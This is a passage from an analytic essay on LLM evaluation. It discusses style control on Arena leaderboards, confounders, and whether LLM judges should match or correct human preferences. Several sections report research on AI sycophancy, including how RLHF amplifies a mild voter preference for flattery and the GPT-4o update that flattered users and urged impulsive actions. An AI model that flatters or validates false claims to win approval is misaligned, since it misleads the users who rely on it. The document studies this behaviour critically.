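| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from the markdown correction than from the length correction. A small coefficient can still move a model several places if its formatting consistently differs from that of models with similar scores. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

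LMSYS had wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low when users' experience suggested otherwise. The new ranking fits that experience better, but it doesn't prove that voters had been misled. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational and that something outside the regression may make answers both longer and better, such as explaining a reasoning problem step by step. The regression would attribute some of the explanation's benefit to length, and style control would then leave that part out of the model's score. LMSYS hoped to address this with randomized trials of length and markdown.

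### Emoji and tone

In April 2025, Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, under the name sentiment control. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbots' answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore the user's messages. Adding these features to the regression lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised the more subdued Claude 3.7. The adjusted human ranking therefore depends partly on a language model's labels.

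Very positive answers won 64% of their battles with neutral ones and 78% with negative ones. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, which Arena thinks is because some users ask a chatbot to roast them. In those conversations the user requested a harsh tone, so a correction for tone may penalize a model for following instructions. Each tone has a single coefficient, which applies both when the user requested that tone and when they didn't, as with an enthusiastic reply to a question about tax law.

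### The default view and two later corrections

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Arena's own pages fit this date but don't state it. The announcement of the site's relaunch as LMArena that month mentions style control as a feature, but not as the default, and the public log of changes to the site's methods doesn't begin until July 2025 (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

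Style control was the default by 26 August 2025, when an entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) made an exception for the search leaderboard, which ranks models that can look things up online. The search leaderboard would default to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and Arena wanted to study them first. As of 2026, Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control.

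Different effects alone didn't have to rule out a correction, because the regression can estimate separate coefficients for search votes. But the four features may mean something different in search answers. For instance, an answer may be longer because it cites its sources, and users may want those sources.

Arena made two further corrections in May 2026. Since March it had been turning 10% of direct chats, in which a user talks to one model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. In these votes it found an advantage for the model on the left, and another for models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term to the regression for each effect, as it had for length. It applied both corrections to the search leaderboard too, although that leaderboard's default view does not correct for style.

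### Confounders and mediators

The mathematics is the same for all of these corrections, but removing a left-hand advantage is much less controversial than removing the effect of formatting. A small causal diagram helps to explain why. Each arrow means "affects":

- Model → content → vote
- Model → formatting → vote
- Content → formatting
- Side of the screen → vote

The third line is there because a model may use a numbered list when it has several steps to explain.

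A confounder is a common cause of the two things whose relationship we want to measure. If a site sent easy questions to one model and hard questions to another, difficulty would be a confounder, because it would affect both which model answered and how people voted. A fair comparison would have to adjust for it. A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. Formatting is a mediator here, because the model produces it and it affects the vote.

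LMSYS calls style a confounder, though it admits that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. Strictly, style can't be a confounder when the site draws the two models at random, because an answer's formatting can't affect which models were drawn. Adjusting for style changes the question from "How often do people prefer this model's answers?" to "How often would they prefer them if both answers had the same formatting?" Both questions are reasonable, but only the first is about the answers people actually get.

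The regression can't fully answer the second question either. Measuring the effect of formatting on votes requires controlling for content, which is a true confounder because it affects both. But the regression represents content with only one score per model. If a model formats more heavily when it has more useful things to say, the formatting coefficient includes some of the value of those things.

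None of this applies to correcting for the side of the screen on which an answer appears. If the site chooses sides at random, neither the model nor its content affects the side, so the correction can't remove any of the model's merit. Formatting is also part of what people get when they choose a model, while the side of the screen isn't.

The case for correcting the same-organization advantage is slightly less clear. A model may continue a conversation more coherently when a model from the same company wrote the earlier turns, in which case its answer is better there, or the user may already like that company's style. But the model won't have this advantage in other conversations. Leaving it in would favour companies whose models people already chat with most, which has little to do with how well a model would serve someone new.

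The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), about Scale AI's arena, includes loading time in its style controls, along with length and markdown. Anyone who chooses a slow model has to put up with the wait, even though it isn't part of the answer. Whether to remove its effect depends on whether the leaderboard is meant to rank answers or products.

### The votes in Compar:IA

The most detailed study of this problem uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models, leaving out ties. They reconstructed what each voter had seen when they voted, so that later turns in a conversation couldn't affect the measurements. Besides formatting and length, they measured readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary.

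These are the increases in the odds of winning for an answer with one standard deviation more of each formatting feature:

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting features | With length and language as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

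All of these estimates account for which model wrote the answer. They shrink as other features enter the regression because bold text, lists and length tend to occur together, so the regression splits the effect among them. An 11% increase in odds would move an even contest only to about 53–47.

Length raised the odds by 8.3% in the full regression, and a more varied vocabulary raised them by 16.8%. Variety was measured within 50-word stretches, so it had almost no correlation with length. It might still reflect how specific an answer was, because technical terms also add variety.

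The effects also varied by task and conversation length. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning in coding requests and 6.1% lower odds in writing requests, though the researchers classified tasks with an unvalidated keyword method. Bold text raised the odds by 30.1% when people voted after a single turn, but by only 7.4% after several turns. Perhaps voters rely less on appearance once they have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. But users decide whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

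Small effects can still change a ranking a lot when a model formats heavily in every answer. Controlling for formatting moved Mistral Large from third to 24th, and the full set of controls moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. In July 2026, the changes were even bigger on Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which has style control on by default. The correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

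Zilinskas and colleagues offer two explanations for the link between formatting and votes. One is that presentation sways people whatever the content, so that style control removes a bias. The other is that better models also organize their answers more clearly, so that style control removes evidence of quality. They ran three checks:

1. Models that used more bold text, lists and headers had higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, which fell to 0.46 after style control. Both explanations predict a positive correlation before the correction. What remains suggests that people also like heavy formatters for other reasons, but those could include length, which this version of the correction left alone.
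2. Bold text had a larger effect among low-rated models (20.3% higher odds) than among high-rated ones (13.5%). That could mean that presentation makes up for weak content. But headers mattered most among high-rated models, and the researchers had sorted the models using the same votes.
3. The more a model formatted, the more its rating fell after the correction, with a correlation of −0.98. This is what subtracting credit for formatting must do, whether or not the model deserved the credit.

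None of the checks can separate the explanations, because both can produce the same votes. Suppose answers with more bold text win 60% of the time, a lead of about 0.4 in log-odds. The content might be equally good, with the bold text adding 0.4. Or models might use more bold text when they have more useful points to make, so that the content adds 0.4 and the bold text adds nothing. The regression coefficient would be 0.4 either way. More votes would make this estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

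Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the rankings with capability benchmarks, which should agree better with the corrected ranking if style control removes a bias that hides capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation across 38 models fell from 0.717 to 0.703 after formatting control. It also fell slightly on the other six benchmarks. None of these changes was clearly different from zero, and the seven small falls are weaker evidence than they look because many of the same models appear in each comparison. Agreement with Arena's human rankings rose slightly, again within the margin of error.

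These comparisons can't show that style control is a mistake, since a benchmark score also misses much of what makes an answer useful. The 38 models also didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, which moved a long way on the public leaderboard. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and using the difference to measure how much a model's rank depends on presentation.

### What a randomized experiment would settle

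An arena could use a program to add or remove an answer's markdown without changing the words, and choose at random which version the voter sees. Good and bad answers would then be equally likely to have markdown, so any difference in win rates between answers with and without it would be due to the formatting.

If the markdown made no difference, the markdown coefficient estimated from ordinary votes must have come from content, and style control would be removing credit that models had earned. If it made as much difference as that coefficient suggests, voters respond to the formatting itself. A result in between would show how much of the correction to keep. About 800 votes would usually be enough to distinguish a 55% win rate for the formatted version from 50%, although testing each task or conversation length separately would take more.

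Some evidence already suggests that formatting can sway people when the content stays the same. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested controlled pairs, each with two versions of one answer, annotators chose the more structured version about nine times in ten. But structure was almost the only thing those annotators could judge. Arena's voters compare answers from different models, and a wrong fact may matter much more to them than a missing header. The experiment should therefore change the formatting within ordinary battles.

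It still wouldn't show why people prefer the formatted version. Formatting might make an answer look more professional, or help people find and remember what they need. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues in learning materials improved memory and understanding on average. A reader who votes for an answer because it was easier to understand isn't obviously making a mistake. To separate these two explanations, researchers could also test how quickly and accurately people answer questions about what they read.

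### Which judge counts as aligned

The choice of ranking can decide which of two judges looks better. In the earlier example, the long-winded model won 53% of the votes but would win only 47% at equal length. Suppose one judge likes length as much as people do and another ignores it, and otherwise they agree with people:

| Judge | Model it ranks first | Matches the raw ranking | Matches the style-controlled ranking |
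| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes length as people do | Long-winded | Yes | No |
| Ignores length | Terse | No | Yes |

Style control affects only system-level agreement, because it produces new scores for models but no new verdicts on single pairs. A developer who trains a judge on Arena's votes and then compares its ranking with Arena's default leaderboard is using two different standards. The judge may agree less with the leaderboard because it learned the voters' style preferences, which the leaderboard corrects for. The meaning of "correlation with Arena" has also changed. Dubois and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval before Arena introduced style control.

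Huang and colleagues provide a small example with real votes. In October 2026 they reported on ten AI agents that each trained the same base model from NVIDIA to be an assistant. People then compared the results with each other and with NVIDIA's own assistant, without knowing which was which. In a second stage, the agents received the votes on their models and had three more days to improve them. A gap of 100 points in the ratings means that the higher-rated model should win 64% of the votes:

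| Assistant | Stage 1, raw | Stage 1, controlled | Stage 2, raw | Stage 2, controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA's own | 1,182 | 1,094 | 1,134 | 1,054 |
| Trained by GPT-6 Astra | 1,161 | 1,095 | 1,041 | 1,061 |
| Trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 796 | 887 | 1,053 | 1,019 |

In stage 2, a judge that ranked these three assistants in the raw order would have a rank correlation of 1 with the raw ratings and −0.5 with the controlled ones. With only three models, the −0.5 is weak evidence, and the controlled lead of the Astra-trained assistant over NVIDIA's is too small to be reliable. But the raw preference for NVIDIA's assistant was strong. It won 39 and lost 18 of 65 extra battles against the Astra-trained assistant. A judge that preferred it that often would agree closely with the voters but differ greatly from the controlled ratings, which rate the two about equally.

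Controlling for style may matter less across a wider range of models. Among the ten trained assistants in stage 1, progress on capability benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the raw human ratings and 0.72 with the controlled ones. WildBench, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to grade chat answers, had a correlation of 0.95 with the raw ratings, and its correlation with the controlled ratings was also statistically significant. Style control is more likely to change how good a judge appears when the models have similar ratings, as they do at the top of a leaderboard.

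The controlled ranking also depends on whose votes supply the style coefficients. Huang and colleagues estimated theirs separately for each stage:

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, stage 1 | RSI Arena, stage 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Stage 1 had only 795 votes and stage 2 had 1,096, so much of the change between stages could be chance. But the coefficients for lists were clearly above Arena's in both stages, so a developer who applied Arena's coefficients to these votes would get different controlled ratings, and possibly a different best judge.

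Style control doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of writing more. After seeing the votes, DeepSeek's agent raised its assistant's median answer length from 61 tokens to 508. The assistant's style-controlled rating went from 207 points below NVIDIA's in stage 1 to 35 points below in stage 2. The longer answers may have been more complete, or the length term may not fully account for such a large increase in length. The assistant's benchmark progress rose by only four percentage points, but most of those benchmarks test specific skills and wouldn't measure whether an answer had become more helpful to read.

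## Should preferences that people and judges share be corrected?

Suppose voters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 62% of the time, and an LLM judge does the same. The judge is unbiased under the human-matched standard, which compares its preferences with people's. Under the zero-effect standard, flattery should have no effect on the judge's choices, so the developer should remove the preference. Which standard to use depends on what the judge is for and how much people's verdicts can be trusted.

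### The argument for matching people

The case for leaving a shared preference alone goes like this:

1. An LLM judge stands in for human verdicts.
2. A stand-in is wrong only where it departs from what it stands in for.
3. So a preference that the judge and people hold equally strongly is no error, and correcting it would create one.

The first premise holds for some uses. A company that wants to predict which of two chatbots its customers will choose would do worse if it ignored their taste for long answers. But many developers collect votes as evidence of which answer is better or, like Kleinkop and colleagues, which one follows a policy. A judge that copies the voters' mistakes then copies flaws in the evidence. Even *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* acknowledges that some gaps between judges and people may be positive, because the bias is in the human judgments.

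People give different verdicts depending on who they are and how carefully they read, which is a problem for the second premise. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how experts, crowd workers and language models annotated supportive conversations. In some conversations, one crowd worker read a reply as dismissive while another read it as validating. The experts never split that way on those conversations, and in the study's examples the language models agreed with the experts. A judge that disagrees with crowd workers on such conversations may be reading them better. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text annotation, language models agreed with human annotators who weren't crowd workers about as well as those annotators agreed with each other. Crowd workers agreed with them less.

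A defender of matching can answer that the developer should match the experts instead. That answer works only if someone decides that the experts' verdicts count for more, and the verdicts alone aren't enough to decide that.

### The argument for correcting

The opposing argument needs more premises:

1. Human verdicts err in predictable directions.
2. A judge that serves as a target or a reward magnifies those errors.
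3. Evaluators can identify the errors well enough for a correction to do more good than harm.
4. So they should correct a judge even where it matches people.

The third premise often goes unstated, and it is the hardest to defend. Xu and colleagues proved that a judge's verdicts alone can't show whether it prefers longer answers for their length or for their quality. The same is true of people's votes. Before calling a preference a mistake, an evaluator needs outside information, such as a fact check or two versions of the same answer.

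### Evidence that raters err

The early evidence dates from 2023, when models were much weaker. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowd workers mark errors in answers and another group rate the answers' overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models sound either cautious or authoritative, and checked 300 of the answers themselves. The crowd workers missed more factual errors when an answer sounded confident. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, although this may be partly because good answers tend to sound confident.

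Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji reported in the same year that raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists other biases from research of that period, including overlooking fallacies, deferring to authority and preferring attractive presentation.

A later result seems to suggest the opposite. *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment* (Kamoda, Asai and colleagues, 2025) found that factuality predicted the overall quality ratings of long answers better than any other aspect. The two findings are compatible if people care about accuracy but can't always detect errors, and so don't mark answers down for the ones they miss.

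In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used 266 common misconceptions to test whether people prefer truthful answers to sycophantic ones. Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a false belief. Crowd workers compared an answer that explained why the user was wrong with a persuasive one that agreed with the user. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The workers didn't hold these beliefs themselves, so vanity doesn't explain their mistakes. They couldn't look anything up, and they sometimes found the false answer convincing.

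Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 comparisons from the HH-RLHF preference data. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer won, though truthful answers were also more likely to win. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to the question with a better definition. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so they had a language model assess both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. On a test set, its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority of human labellers 92% of the time. They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries:

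| Source of the votes | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and on Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The preference was often strongest when agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right. This weakens the claim that people generally reward flattery.

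The last column is more worrying, at least for Arena. But it may cover only about a hundred comparisons per dataset, and the two answers in an Arena comparison usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may also have been better in other ways. The first premise is therefore well supported for confident errors, but whether it holds for flattery depends on who votes.

### What training does to a shared preference

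A judge can match people perfectly and still train a model that behaves in a way few of them would choose. Reinforcement learning often rewards high-scoring answers while penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty and $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, the ideal result is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

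Suppose flattery adds $h$ to the reward and has no connection with the rest of the answer's score. Training then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by $e^{h/\beta}$. Voters who choose flattery 62% of the time give it an $h$ of about 0.5. If half of the model's answers flatter the user before training, the share afterwards is:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of answers that flatter |
| --- | --- |
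| 1 | 62% |
| 0.25 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

A mild preference among voters has become a nearly universal habit in the model, without any disagreement between judge and voters.

A defender of matching can reply that training magnifies good features in the same way, and nobody minds a model that is correct 99% of the time. That is true, so the second premise isn't enough to support the argument by itself. Magnifying a feature does harm if the votes for it were mistaken, or if people like it less the more they get of it. For example, people may enjoy one compliment but tire of getting one in every reply, and votes on single answers won't show this.

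A similar problem arose in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

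OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the users who tried the model in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after the rollout, and later described the launch as "the wrong call". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

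OpenAI released several changes together, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says only that user feedback likely amplified it. But those ratings came directly from people, so an LLM judge that predicted them perfectly would have pushed the model in the same direction, and closer agreement with those users wouldn't have reduced the flattery.

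Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy, can lead a judge to favour sycophancy. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to do so, and Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each, one emphasizing the value and one emphasizing its opposite. For each rubric, they trained a Llama 3.2 3B model with a judge that used it. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposite and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap between the paired models was 0.3 points after ten steps and was larger at every later check.

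Three points is a small effect, given that the researchers had searched for values likely to produce one. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. Sharma and colleagues also got mixed results. Two forms of sycophancy became less common when they generated several answers and kept the one that a preference model scored highest, but two forms became more common during reinforcement learning. The reward was also higher for truthful answers, so the outcome depended on what else increased it and on how the model could raise its score.

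A judge may also exaggerate people's tastes before any further training begins. In controlled pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the five features they studied had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Matching the judge to people would remove this exaggeration, but not the growth from 62% to 99%.

### Benchmarks with a right answer

On some questions, evaluators can identify mistaken votes without relying on their own taste. Like LLMBar, RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a judge picks the right answer when the wrong one may look better. RM-Bench, which tests reward models, presents right and wrong answers in different styles, so a model may have to choose between a short correct answer and a long, formatted wrong one. JudgeBench contains 350 items labelled for objective correctness, including mathematics and coding problems.

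The results for JudgeBench look very different from agreement with people's preferences. In spring 2026, *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges on JudgeBench and on MT-Bench, whose labels record what people preferred. These are five of them:

| Judge | Agreement with preferences (MT-Bench) | Correct answers chosen (JudgeBench) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
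| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |

Gemini and Llama differ by less than a point in how well they match people's judgements, but by 30 points in how well they find the correct answer. By kappa, Llama ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with people might easily choose one that can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones on hard problems.

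This doesn't mean that MT-Bench's labellers ignored correctness. They often disagreed with each other, so even a much better judge has little room to improve on that benchmark. Many of its questions also have no single right answer.

On the LLMBar benchmark, Soumik found that making the judge reason step by step before its verdict was the best single strategy for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. So some of a judge's bias toward superficially appealing answers comes from giving a verdict without reasoning first, and a developer can reduce that bias without deciding how much style should count.

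A judge that can find the correct answer may still give correctness little weight when grading ordinary conversations. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that LLM judges prioritized style over factuality and safety, and that their preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following. Better judges have appeared since, but high scores on JudgeBench alone don't show that the problem is gone, because its labels are based only on correctness.

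These benchmarks support the third premise for questions that have an answer key. An evaluator can't use them to decide how friendly a correct answer should be or whether it needs a list.

### Preferences that people would stand by

A middle position is that judges should match what people endorse after checking the facts and thinking about it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, offer the fullest defence of something close to this. Drawing on decades of survey research, they argue that some votes don't express a preference. A person without an opinion may answer to be cooperative. Someone else may form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, and choose differently tomorrow. A genuine preference should stay stable over time and across different wordings of the question, predict what the person chooses, and fit with their related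 attitudes.

In two datasets of human feedback on AI, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency systematically leaned in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. So the choice of whose ratings to count can change the results substantially. The reversals don't establish that the remaining raters were right, and excluding inconsistent raters might remove people who find the task difficult or who see it differently.

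Consistency also doesn't guarantee good judgement. A rater who always falls for a confident tone will pass every test of stability. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", and so looks reliable while measuring something other than what the developer intended. To find out what people endorse on reflection, a developer would have to do more:

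1. Record each rater's first vote.
2. Give the rater a fact check of both answers, or the time and tools to do one, and ask again.
3. Repeat some pairs a few weeks later in a different order.
4. Show raters which features their votes favoured, and ask whether those features should count.

The judge would then learn from the later votes, which would be slow to collect. At the pace of the graduate students who fact-checked Arena battles, a thousand comparisons would take about 67 hours, nearly seven times as long as AlpacaEval's crowd workers needed.

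Two objections are more serious. The first is that whoever writes the fact check decides what the rater learns, and can steer the second vote. The second is that people may misjudge what helps them. A reader might say that bold text shouldn't count and still find the key sentence faster because of it. Publishing both votes would let others see what the extra information changed, and a reading test could settle whether bold text helps.

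After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI announced an easier approach, giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could reveal a feature that pleases people at first but annoys them after a month. But it may miss emotional over-reliance, one of OpenAI's concerns, because a user who depends on a chatbot's approval may stay satisfied for a long time.

### Separate scores for quality and style

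Another option is to report two scores and let readers decide how much style matters, much as Zilinskas and colleagues recommended publishing two rankings for Compar:IA. A hospital could then choose a chatbot for its accuracy, while a games company could give more weight to style.

This depends on whether raters can score style and quality separately, and Hosking and colleagues found that they struggle to. Some of their raters saw an answer a model had written for a different question. The raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in it, although neither depends on the question. A bad overall impression had affected the specific scores. So even when people score quality separately, their scores will still partly reflect style, unless they rely on a fact check or a test.

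Separate scores also don't settle what to do in training, where the reward usually has to be one number. If a developer combines them as

$$r=\text{quality}+w\cdot\text{style}$$

then $w=0$ removes the influence of style, and setting $w$ to the weight that voters give style matches the voters. The developer is back at the original choice, though the weight is now in plain view.

### Five features put to the test

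The positions are easier to compare on particular features. For each feature, we can ask whether it helps the reader, whether raters would endorse its influence on their votes, and whether any benefit would survive once developers train models to produce it. Some of these answers are judgements, because nobody has run the relevant experiment:

| Feature | Does it help? | Would raters endorse it? | Does the benefit survive training? |
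| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Padding | No | No | There is none to lose |
| Useful detail | Yes, when the question needs it | Yes | Only if the reward can tell it from padding |
| Bold text | Probably, in moderation | Unclear | Not if models put everything in bold |
| Confident error | No | Not once they know of the error | No, models learn to sound surer |
| Flattery | Rarely | Probably not, if they notice it | No, constant praise means nothing |

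In the controlled pairs, people disliked padding but LLM judges overvalued it, so the preference is not shared. Matching people is the stricter standard here, because it would make a judge penalize padding, while removing the effect would only make the judge indifferent to it.

Voters and careful readers both want to give credit for useful detail, and removing the influence of length would take that credit away. Matching people's preferences keeps the credit, but training can make it unreliable. Text that only looks detailed may be easier for a model to produce when it is rewarded for detail, and such text was enough to persuade GPT-4o-mini in tests by Xu and colleagues. A reward would be safer if it checked the content of the extra sentences rather than their number.

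The positions conflict over bold text. All of them would remove the excess liking for it that Bridge found in judges, but existing votes can't show whether the liking that people share is a superficial taste or arises because bold text helps them read. Bold text also works by standing out, so if training led a model to put half of every answer in bold, readers would lose whatever help it gave them. Until someone runs a randomized test, publishing rankings with and without a correction for bold text seems better than assuming either explanation.

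**Confident error.** When raters trust a wrong answer because it sounds confident, a judge that matches their first votes repeats their mistake. Removing the influence of tone would help a little, but the judge would still have to find the error. LLM judges have a related weakness. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and they consistently preferred a well-structured but faulty chain of reasoning to a short direct answer. The remedy is a label from someone who has checked the facts. This overrules the raters' votes but respects their values, since hardly anyone wants to be misinformed.

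Training on human preferences can make this case worse. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models they tested when rated quality was equal. They call this evidence preliminary because it comes from only one model, which differed from the others in many ways.

Annotators showed almost no preference for flattery in the controlled pairs, so aligning LLM judges with them would remove nearly all of the judges' preference for it. But the annotators were reading compliments meant for someone else. Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, and their votes favoured agreement much more when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. A judge trained on those votes could learn to favour flattery while matching them closely.

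Removing the influence of agreement altogether would also be a mistake, because users are often right. The correction should depend on whether the user's claim is valid, as in the definition Bhattacharjee and colleagues use. A judge that subtracts a fixed number of points for every "you're right" would penalize a chatbot for confirming a correct diagnosis.

### Whose taste replaces the voters'?

A developer who decides that voters shouldn't care about warmth or formatting may only be replacing one taste with another, and the voters at least outnumber the developer. An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows how easily this happens. They asked for criteria for "social harmony", without mentioning sycophancy, and got a rubric that rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A judge using this rubric would apply that rule to every answer,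 though few voters would agree to it if asked.

Correcting a shared preference is easier to justify when the correction doesn't depend on taste. If an answer gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the evaluator can point to the right one, and people can check it whatever style of writing they prefer. A correction also has some authority when the raters themselves have changed their minds. An evaluator who simply finds lists ugly, with no factual check or agreement from the raters, has a very weak case for overruling them.

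Leaving the votes uncorrected isn't neutral either. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer who trains a judge on either dataset chooses one of these preferences, perhaps without noticing.

Letting each user decide would avoid imposing one taste on everyone, and OpenAI promised users a choice of personalities after withdrawing its update. This works well for tone and length, but personalization can affect accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14, by an average of seven percentage points, and by 21 points for GPT-4o mini. The profiles and messages were synthetic, so the increase in real use may differ. Still, a user can reasonably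 ask for short, friendly answers without wanting the chatbot to agree with false claims.

Some precautions make it harder for a developer who overrules voters to pass off a private taste as a correction. The developer can name the features it will correct for, and give its reasons, before seeing how the correction changes the ranking. Otherwise it may be tempted to keep the corrections that favour its own model. It can also publish the uncorrected results, so that others can see how much the correction changes them. Finally, it can ask new raters whether they accept the rule, and drop the rule if they understand the reasons and still reject it.
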